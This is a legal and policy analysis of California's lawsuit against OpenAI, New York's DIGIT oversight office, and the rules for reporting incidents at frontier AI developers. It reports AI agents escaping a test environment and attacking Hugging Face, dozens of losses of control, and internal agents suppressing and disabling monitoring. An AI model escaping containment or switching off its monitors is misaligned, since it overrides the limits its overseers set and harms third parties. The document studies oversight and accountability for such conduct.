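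Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, where an expert private body writes the standards and a government regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private organisations to work out how to achieve them. That would keep both legislators and companies from writing the technical rules, but the licensed organisations would have to avoid competing for customers by being lenient.

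## California's investigation and lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about how carefully it ran the tests. His case depends partly on showing that OpenAI broke its own safety policies, which is close to what SB 53 penalises, but he sued under two much older laws that apply to any business in the state. No court has ruled on the allegations.

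### From the attack to the subpoena

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the attack lasted about two and a half days. Around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

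OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The delay matters to the state's case because Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests. They also allege that the company ignored or missed signs of an escape in the preceding weeks.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on Politico's reporting, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". At a conference that month, he said the office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

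On 30 September, Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which lets him demand information before filing any lawsuit. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said his office was also asking about other security incidents and dangers linked to OpenAI's models, beyond Hugging Face.

The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI responded to the Attorney General's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI denies stonewalling, and its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

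OpenAI's account that it engaged with the office and Bonta's account that it had not answered his questions could both be accurate if, for example, OpenAI held ten briefings but never handed over its monitoring logs. In a briefing, a company chooses what to tell investigators, who can't check what they hear without the underlying records.

The European Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring an information request, but a California Attorney General who is unhappy with the response to a subpoena normally has to ask a court to enforce it. The lawsuit Bonta filed 47 days after serving the September subpoena gives him another way to get the records.

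### More than 80 incidents

Bonta's lawyers write in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The state claims the company had publicly disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the total is higher than the number outside researchers had found.

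The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that opened a web page it should not have and an agent that copied medical records could both count as a loss of control. If most of the about 50 undisclosed cases were milder ones, OpenAI could reasonably say that publishing each one would have told the public little. Pusateri said the company had not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

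That explanation is somewhat at odds with a promise OpenAI made on 16 September, when it published a framework for disclosing such incidents. According to Reuters, the company said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The state could cite this promise against OpenAI, although the company might answer that it was still reviewing some cases in November.

The state alleges that agents got into a health statistics portal run by the Australian government in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and that others gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report, in early October, that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*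 (2026).

The June incident only partly supports the state's case. If OpenAI knew about it at the time, the July attack would look much more foreseeable. But Bonta's lawyers write that OpenAI and others identified the similar attacks after July. If OpenAI missed the June incident for weeks, that is better evidence of poor monitoring than of recklessness.

The EU's AI Office also asked OpenAI on 6 November how many incidents there had been. California published its figure ten days later, so the Office can now compare OpenAI's reply with what the company told Bonta.

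### The two claims

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. A practice counts as fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone.

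The state uses OpenAI's safety policies as evidence for its claim about misleading statements. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If a court agrees that OpenAI promised this monitoring and did not provide it, the state will have shown much of what it would need to prove that a company broke its framework.

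OpenAI could argue in its defence that it had already told the public about the weakness, because it admitted in its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that its monitoring of staff use was limited. The state could reply that very few customers read system cards, and that a warning about staff use did not tell them how the company ran its cyberattack tests. The disclosure could also hurt OpenAI, because it shows that the company knew five months before the attack that its monitoring was limited.

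The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. A court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct, and the state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any value in unsafe testing. The state does not have to identify a false statement, so this claim could also succeed against a company that had made no promises.

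The nuisance claim looks harder to win because it rests largely on harm that might happen. Bonta's lawyers write that any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet could be at risk in a future incident. California courts have applied nuisance law to harmful products before, but in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was harmful, the paint was already in the houses. OpenAI can argue that a risk of future attacks is not yet a nuisance, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

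Pusateri's main public response, in a statement to NPR, was that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked into systems they should not have entered, which partly supports his claim. OpenAI might use this to argue that it met the industry's normal standard of care. But if every major developer had noticed the problem, OpenAI would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen an escape, and foreseeability is central to the state's case.

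### Whether the state is using SB 53

The state appears not to be suing under SB 53 directly. The front page of the complaint names only the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 et seq.) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. The state seeks the $2,500 per violation available under the Unfair Competition Law, rather than SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

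The complaint could still rely on SB 53 indirectly. California courts let a plaintiff prove an "unlawful" business practice by showing that the defendant broke another law, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI violated SB 53 and that this was also unfair competition, without listing SB 53 on the front page. Neither the complaint's opening paragraphs nor the main press reports mention this argument, so it is unclear whether he has made it. He could instead rely on other laws, such as those against unauthorised access to computers.

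Bonta may have had good reasons to avoid SB 53. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, he would first have to establish which document the act enforces, the Preparedness Framework or the newer Frontier Governance Framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading promises in any document. SB 53 also excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, while the fraud test in the Unfair Competition Law has no such exception. Finally, SB 53's rule on false statements covers only a company's claims about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, and OpenAI could argue that its general assurances about test environments concerned neither.

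The lawsuit doesn't prevent a later case under SB 53, because the act leaves California's other laws in place. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the state under SB 53 is a separate question.

### What general law adds and what it lacks

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be sued | Large frontier developers | Any business |
| What the state must show | A missing document, an unreported incident, a false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, or a broken framework | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice, or serious harm to the public |
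| What the state can win | Civil penalties | Court orders, return of money, surrender of profits and smaller civil penalties |
| Tests on unreleased models | Covered mainly through the company's own framework and its summaries of internal risks | Covered if the tests endanger or mislead the public |
| What the company must publish or file in advance | A framework, transparency reports, summaries and incident reports | Nothing |

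Court orders may be the most useful remedy that the general laws add to SB 53. SB 53's penalty section provides only for payments, so a company could pay and carry on as before. A court order could require OpenAI to change how it works. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order the company to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. An order might forbid OpenAI to run cyberattack tests unless someone who can stop them is watching. If the company disobeyed, it would be in contempt of court.

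To get such an order, the state would have to persuade the judge that the danger continues. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and, according to the complaint, resumed on 1 October. Bonta can argue that six days was too short to fix the problem, especially since OpenAI reported the weaknesses in its monitoring shortly afterwards. The judge would also have to write an order that engineers could follow, even though the best methods change every few months.

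The state also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition and to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. The amount would be hard to calculate because OpenAI did not sell the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, so it earned nothing from the attack itself. The state would probably need to show that customers bought other products partly because they believed the company's safety assurances, and then estimate how much of the revenue came from that belief.

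The general laws also have the advantage of applying to conduct inside a test environment regardless of what the company wrote about it. SB 53 covers tests on unreleased models, such as those in the July attack, mainly by holding the company to its own promises. If a developer had promised only "appropriate" isolation during tests, Bonta would have little to enforce under SB 53, but in a nuisance case he could still argue that the isolation was inadequate.

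The state could also learn more from the lawsuit than it did from the subpoena. During discovery, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Ho expects this could produce a fuller account of what happened. It could establish, for instance, what OpenAI counted among its 80 incidents and who knew about each one. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A settlement could still give the state the changes it wants, but the public might never see the evidence.

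General law has serious gaps for checking safety frameworks, though. It doesn't require a company to write one, file reports or disclose incidents, so an Attorney General usually investigates after something has gone wrong. In this case, Hugging Face noticed the attack, but if an escaped agent had copied files without disturbing anything, the Attorney General might have had nothing to investigate.

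A lawsuit for misleading the public also requires the company to have said something misleading, so a developer that published no safety policy would be safer from this claim than OpenAI, which published a detailed one. SB 53 removes that advantage for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a framework. The two laws therefore work better together, since a judge can use the Unfair Competition Law to order a company to stop misleading people about the promises in its framework.

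### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta has another source of authority that applies only to OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it planned to move to a for-profit structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. They could have complicated or even halted it, because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex (2025).

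Bonta cleared the restructuring later that year and signed a binding agreement with the company. Shopifreaks reports that the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security.

Enforcing this agreement could be more direct than pursuing either claim in the lawsuit, because Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke a commitment to the state, but not that anyone was deceived or that the public suffered. He could request the committee's records to check whether it reviewed the experimental models before the July tests and what staff told it about the isolation of the test environment. If the committee never discussed those models, OpenAI might answer that the commitment covers only models it intends to release. That would be a dispute about the agreement's wording, much like the one over the Preparedness Framework's safeguard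 for internal deployment.

The complaint's front page contains no claim for breach of the agreement. Bonta may prefer laws that he could later use against developers that never made such a deal with him, such as Anthropic. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations also asked him to revisit the agreement, arguing that it did not adequately protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Suing for breach would raise the question of whether the agreement's safety terms had been strong enough.

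### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced its state's part in the demand in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A preservation letter doesn't give the states any documents, but a company that destroyed records after receiving one would be in a much worse position if the states sued.

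Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the attack. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of hiding the risks of ChatGPT, particularly to children. Like California, Florida alleges a public nuisance, so a ruling there could influence how the judge in California's case sees the theory, though it would not bind a California court. In October, a group of eight states sued over harm to ChatGPT's users.

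The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, is conducting an inquiry into the whole industry. Myrow notes that the commission's investigations can take years, and California, as OpenAI's home state, may get an order sooner.

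## New York's financial regulator as supervisor of AI developers

New York is setting up an office, DIGIT, that will hear from AI developers every quarter, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California's Attorney General, by contrast, announced his investigation of OpenAI after its agents had attacked another company. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, developers can register, but no deadlines apply yet, and neither DIGIT nor New York's Attorney General can penalise anyone under the act.

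### How the job went to a financial regulator

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave supervision to other agencies. Developers would have reported incidents to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* says both could have seen unredacted copies of each developer's safety protocol, the bill's name for a framework. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

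Governor Hochul's agreement with lawmakers in December 2025 created an oversight office in DFS that would "assess large frontier developers", according to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The amendment of March 2026 put that office, DIGIT, into law. It also dropped two of the tools that would have helped DIGIT most, the yearly audit and the state's right to see unredacted documents. Developers must still keep the full versions, but no clause entitles DIGIT to read them.

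The amendment's findings explain why the state wants transparency and incident reports, but not why it chose a financial regulator. In the governor's release, Kaitlin Asrow, then acting head of DFS, pointed to the department's rules on how financial companies adopt AI. The state probably chose DFS for practical reasons. The department already registers companies, charges them for their supervision, handles confidential filings and writes rules, and the amended act needs an agency that can do all of these.

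New York formed the Department of Financial Services (DFS) in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments, a purpose still stated in *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 102* (Public.Law). The law firm Alston & Bird describes the RAISE Act as a significant expansion of the department's authority, which now covers large AI developers outside finance.

Hochul announced DIGIT in her January 2026 State of the State address, and its remit is wider than AI developers. The New York Governor's Office's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium* calls it a central body for digital safety and technological governance, which will "first focus" on the RAISE Act. Later work on other online harms could compete for the same staff. The act doesn't use the name DIGIT. It gives powers to an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent, who heads the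 department. DIGIT has only those powers over AI developers unless another law adds to them.

### A developer's first year

Company B, a fictional private developer, has its headquarters in San Francisco, an office in Manhattan and $2 billion in revenue. It must first register with the state by setting up an account on the online portal, confirming that the person filing may act for it, and submitting a disclosure statement by 1 January. The portal opened in November, so companies have just over seven weeks to file.

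The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what the statement must contain. Company B must give every name under which it does business, the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices, and three contact people. Because it is private, it must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it now or did in the past five years. If it were listed on a stock exchange, it would name only owners of 50% or more. Three investment funds with 8% each would therefore appear in Company B's statement, but a public company with the same shareholders would not have to name them.

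The statutory list does not cover the company's models, computing power or framework. However, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT can add questions. A sensible one would be which of the company's models exceed the computing threshold.

Company B must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A new investor with 6% would presumably count as a material change, so a company that raises money often may have to file several times within the first two years. Journalists and rivals can check DIGIT's public list of filers and point out developers missing from it.

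Company B also has to pay for its supervision. DFS will divide the full cost of administering the act among the large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", much as it already charges banks and insurers for its work. The act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If supervision cost $6 million a year and four companies had registered, with revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion, equal shares would be $1.5 million each. Shares proportional to revenue would range from $60,000 for the smallest company to $3.6 million for the largest. Under either method, a company that fails to register raises the others' bills, which gives them a reason to report it.

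From 1 January 2027, Company B must have its framework on its website. The act doesn't require it to send the framework to DIGIT, so for now DIGIT would read the same version as the public. Company B must, however, send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. According to the National Law Review, DFS guidance makes these due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, so the first-quarter summary would be due on 30 April.

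DIGIT's first annual report is due from 1 January 2028. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, it must contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, any recommended changes to the act, and anything else DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report goes to the governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two technology committees. The state described it as a public report in its September announcement, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, but the act only requires DIGIT to send it to those officials. If only a handful of companies have registered, removing a company's name will not hide its identity very well, so DIGIT may have to leave out much of what would interest a reader.

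### How far a review of frameworks can go

The act directs DIGIT to review incident reports but does not mention reviewing frameworks. DIGIT's staff can still read them, and the governor's promise that the office would assess developers suggests that they will. But a review has no legal effect by itself, because DIGIT cannot approve or reject a framework or order the company to strengthen it.

DIGIT can still use what it finds. If a framework omits one of the ten required subjects, or covers one in a sentence when the act calls for detail, DIGIT can tell the Attorney General. If every framework is weak on the same subject, DIGIT can say so in the annual report and ask the legislature for a minimum standard. It could also ask the company to improve the document, and a company that expects to deal with DIGIT for years may well agree.

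DIGIT's power to make rules may matter more than its reviews. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets it add reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and gives sending frameworks to the office as an example. Such a rule might give DIGIT the unredacted versions that the amendment denied it. Companies would want to know who else could read them, since the act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law but does not mention frameworks. They would have to rely on that law's general protection for trade secrets.

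DFS could model a stronger rule on its cybersecurity regulation for financial companies. Since 2023, that regulation has required each company's most senior executive and its head of information security to sign a yearly statement certifying that the company materially complied or acknowledging where it did not. A similar rule for AI developers would make Company B state every year whether it had followed its framework. The state could penalize the company for a false statement and use an admitted breach as evidence.

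DIGIT's rulemaking power has limits. All the examples in the rulemaking section concern information, so DIGIT would have a weak legal basis for setting a minimum score on a safety test. Rules also require public notice and comment, which takes months. Guidance is quicker but normally isn't binding in the same way. The act requires summaries every three months or on another agreed schedule, but the 30-day deadline comes from guidance. If Company B sent its summary on the 35th day, the state would struggle to prove a violation from the guidance alone.

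### What DIGIT can do without the Attorney General

DIGIT can itself penalize a company only for operating in New York without a current disclosure statement, putting false information in the statement or failing to pay its share of the costs. After notice and a hearing, it may fine the company $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or the false information remains uncorrected, and recover any unpaid share of the costs. A full year's fines would total $365,000, less than 0.08% of the revenue of the smallest company that the duty covers. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against companies that fail to register would work.

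The drafting may also cause trouble. The penalty clause refers to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, although it does define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably treat the phrase as a drafting error, but a company contesting a fine would raise the issue.

Apart from DIGIT's daily fine, the act's penalties require a lawsuit. Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), only the Attorney General can seek the larger penalties, such as those for violating a safety framework. A missing disclosure statement probably also counts as a failure to transmit a required document, in which case the Attorney General could seek these penalties in addition to DIGIT's fine.

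| Action | DIGIT | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Write rules and add reporting duties | Yes | No |
| Register developers and charge them for supervision | Yes | No |
| Act on a missing disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, after a hearing | Probably up to $1 million, in court |
| Penalise a broken framework or a false statement about it | No, but it can refer the case | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, in court |
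| Demand records that a company is withholding | No express power | Subpoena, under general law |
| Inspect premises or test a model | No express power | Only through a court case |

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General subpoena businesses over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality and ask a court to order them to stop. This could make registration harder to ignore than the daily fine alone would. The RAISE Act forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, so a company that paid $1,000 a day and carried on would be breaking the law persistently. The Act leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the Attorney General could use both laws.

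### Why DIGIT cannot examine a developer as DFS examines a bank

Under New York's Banking Law, DFS examiners can inspect a bank's books and question its officers under oath. If they find the bank unsafe, the department can take it over, as it did with Signature Bank in March 2023. A bank has little choice but to cooperate, because it needs the department's authorisation to do business.

DIGIT has no comparable power over an AI developer. The RAISE Act does not provide for on-site examinations, subpoenas or access to models. DFS would find it hard to use its powers under other laws, because the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and the department ordinarily regulates financial products and services. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014) describes these largely by reference to companies regulated under the banking and insurance laws, and a chatbot subscription doesn't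 look like such a product. DIGIT could not easily add the missing powers by rule either, since a rule that let its staff enter a company's offices would go well beyond a reporting requirement.

Suppose Company B commits in its framework to assess the risks of its internal use of models every month, but its first-quarter summary describes only two assessments. DIGIT writes to the contact person named in the disclosure statement to ask about the third. The act makes that person responsible for receiving inquiries from the office but does not expressly require an answer. If Company B doesn't respond, DIGIT can send the summary to the Attorney General, who can subpoena the records and go to court if the company resists.

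DIGIT might be able to shorten this process with a rule requiring companies to answer its follow-up questions in writing within, say, 15 days. If a company did not answer, the Attorney General could sue it for failing to submit a required document, without first proving that it had broken its framework.

### The Attorney General's AI unit

New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The unit has not been able to bring a case under the RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, but it will be important once the act takes effect. A lawyer who mostly handles consumer fraud would need time to learn what a capability threshold is or why it matters which version of a model a company tested. A permanent unit can retain that knowledge between cases.

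The unit and DIGIT will depend on each other. DIGIT will see the confidential summaries and incident reports but cannot sue over most of what they reveal. The Attorney General can sue but has no right under the act to receive those documents directly. DIGIT must consider passing them on where appropriate, but it doesn't have to do so, and the Attorney General doesn't have to act on them. Documents that DIGIT passes on stay exempt from public records requests. Regular meetings between the two offices would probably do more than the statute to keep warnings from being overlooked.

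The Attorney General can also act without a referral. A published framework, a press report or a tip from an employee would be enough to begin an investigation, as in California.

### The Binghamton center

New York is also creating its own testing capacity at the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University. The state announced the center in January 2026 with $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and $25 million from the state university system, according to *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, from the Governor's Office. Governor Hochul launched it on 10 November, the day the registration portal opened.

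CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that about 80 researchers at the center will test AI systems for safety and security. They will check whether people can manipulate a system or get dangerous results from it. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) names the interim directors as Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University. The center will use computers from Empire AI, a consortium of universities with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment. Morrisett told CBS News that he hoped to work on stopping AI agents from escaping test environments with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how software behaves.

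The center will also help DIGIT review frameworks, which could make up for the office's lack of experience. Its researchers can judge whether a promised test would detect the danger it targets. They can also check some public claims. If Company B reported that its released model refused 98% of dangerous biology questions, the center could ask the model 500 such questions of its own. If the model answered 90 of them, it would have refused only 82%. Company B could say that the center's questions were different, but the Attorney General would have a reason to ask how the company arrived at its figure.

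Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. The RAISE Act gives it no right to access unreleased models or versions without safety filters. The center could not have examined the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, and it cannot tell whether a company ran the in-house tests it promised.

It is also unclear how much DIGIT may show the center's researchers. DIGIT must restrict reports on internal use to authorised personnel. It might be able to authorise a few professors, but a developer could object that university researchers are not DIGIT's personnel. If the researchers see only the published framework, they can comment on whether it is adequate but can say little about whether the company follows it.

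### Whether a financial regulator suits the job

The law firm Jones Walker contrasts DFS's "established reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement" with California's choice of an emergency-services office. The contrast is fair, since Cal OES coordinates responses to fires and earthquakes and does not normally supervise companies. Since 2017, DFS has required financial companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets for developers. In January 2025, PayPal agreed to pay the department $2 million after staff without the right training changed its systems and exposed customers' Social Security numbers. The case was about whether the company had done what its security duties required, which is close to asking whether a developer follows its framework.

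DFS has also regulated an unfamiliar industry before, introducing licences for cryptocurrency companies in 2015, when few regulators had rules for them. Its place among financial regulators may help too. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could securely share confidential AI safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass reports to other governmental entities, so a state without its own frontier AI law could learn of a danger reported only to New York.

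The main objection is that the department knows much more about companies that use AI than about companies that build it. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but no comparable number shows whether a model is likely to deceive its developers. Someone trained to check that a policy exists and has the right signatures might accept a well-organised framework that contains a poor test. The state says DFS already has staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI. Cybersecurity experience should transfer well to questions such as how a company protects its model weights, but less well to judging biological risk.

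DIGIT's lack of legal powers seems a more serious problem than its lack of experience, because it can hire specialists but cannot give itself the right to inspect developers. DFS earned its reputation in industries where it could examine companies, fine them and withdraw their licences. DIGIT has DFS's name and its methods for registering companies and collecting fees, but a developer that refuses to cooperate has much less to fear from DIGIT than a bank would from DFS. DIGIT's influence will depend heavily on how willing the Attorney General is to take up its cases.

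No other New York agency had obvious experience of evaluating frontier models, so choosing a different agency would not have solved the technical problem. Moving the work back to the homeland security division would also have meant building a registration and fee system from scratch. Hochul said in September that she would look for ways to build on the act in the coming months. Giving DIGIT the right to read unredacted frameworks would be a natural first step, since the legislature voted in 2025 to give two other agencies that right.

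## Reports of safety incidents to authorities

DIGIT cannot inspect a developer, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand documents, so both agencies depend on developers to report their own failures. An incident report can show that a safeguard described in a framework did not work. The AI Office has stronger powers, but it also has to know about an incident before it can ask about it.

### What developers must report

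California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. According to the California Legislature's text, it is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
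- a frontier model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of incident require that someone was harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, neither law would require the company to report the theft. The California drafters seem to have chosen this deliberately, because the whistleblower part of SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" separately and also counts a theft of weights that causes property damage or loss.

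New York's original act had a much wider definition. According to JD Supra, it covered known or suspected harm as well as increased risk of harm, including from autonomous model behaviour. The National Law Review also lists the escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical controls. The March 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot's advice contributed to one user's death, the developer might have to report it to the AI Office, but the state definition would cover it only if the developer had lost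 control of the model.

The EU definition also requires harm, and it refers to systems, although Article 55 places the reporting duty on providers of models. The Code of Practice, however, sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. This implies that such breaches are reportable even if nobody is hurt.

### Deadlines and recipients

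| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | EU, for Code signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
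| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same | No separate notice |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | DIGIT | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | An update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

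The Act itself requires only that providers report "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline. Illinois will use a 72-hour deadline, like New York.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as its length. Suppose a company's agents escape and break into a hospital's systems, injuring a patient. The hospital writes to the company on Monday 1 March 2027. On Wednesday, the company's engineers match the attack to their agents and confirm the injury. On Friday 12 March, the company's lawyers conclude that the event is a critical safety incident. New York's deadline would be Saturday 6 March, because the engineers knew enough on Wednesday. The Code's five-day deadline would end on 8 March. California's deadline would be 18 March if discovery means learning the facts, but the company could argue for 27 March by claiming that it discovered a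 *critical safety incident* only when its lawyers concluded that it was one.

California's argument against that reading is strong, because the reading would let a company delay the deadline by delaying legal advice. New York's wording avoids the dispute. A guide in the National Law Review advises companies to decide, while they are still investigating, whether the reporting period has begun.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. If the company had seen its agents moving through the hospital's network before anyone was injured, the rule would probably have applied only if the agents had also deceived the company. Most companies would presumably call the hospital and the police anyway.

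A company could give the 24-hour notice to the FBI or a local police force instead of the agency that supervises it. Infobae, citing DIGIT's website, reports that this notice does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. California's act makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, which leaves some room to argue that a company that has told the police need not also tell Cal OES. It would be safer for Cal OES to rule out that reading in its guidance.

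### What the agencies do with a report

A state report can be very short. Both states' reporting forms cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Signatories to the EU's Code are expected to report much more, including the chain of events, the harm and the victims, an analysis of the cause, what the company has done or plans to do, and any related pattern such as near misses.

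Requiring the company to explain why the event qualifies as a safety incident may discourage it from reporting when it is unsure. It would have to argue in writing that the event meets the definition, and an Attorney General could later quote that argument in court.

Cal OES must review reports from developers, but SB 53 does not set a deadline for the review or require Cal OES to investigate, reply or warn anyone. Cal OES may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first "strongly" consider risks such as exposing trade secrets. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives DIGIT similar discretion, but also directs it to consider sending reports to the Attorney General. SB 53 has no such instruction, although only California's Attorney General can sue a company for failing to report.

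New York can also ask for more information after the first report, because the New York State Senate's amending act lets DIGIT require "post-critical safety incident information" by rule. A rule requiring updates every four weeks, as the Code does, would fit that wording well.

In both states, the agency can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer that chooses to follow it also satisfies the state's reporting rule. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each report it makes to federal authorities. California does not require a copy, so Cal OES might stop receiving incident reports directly if it designated a federal rule.

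### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

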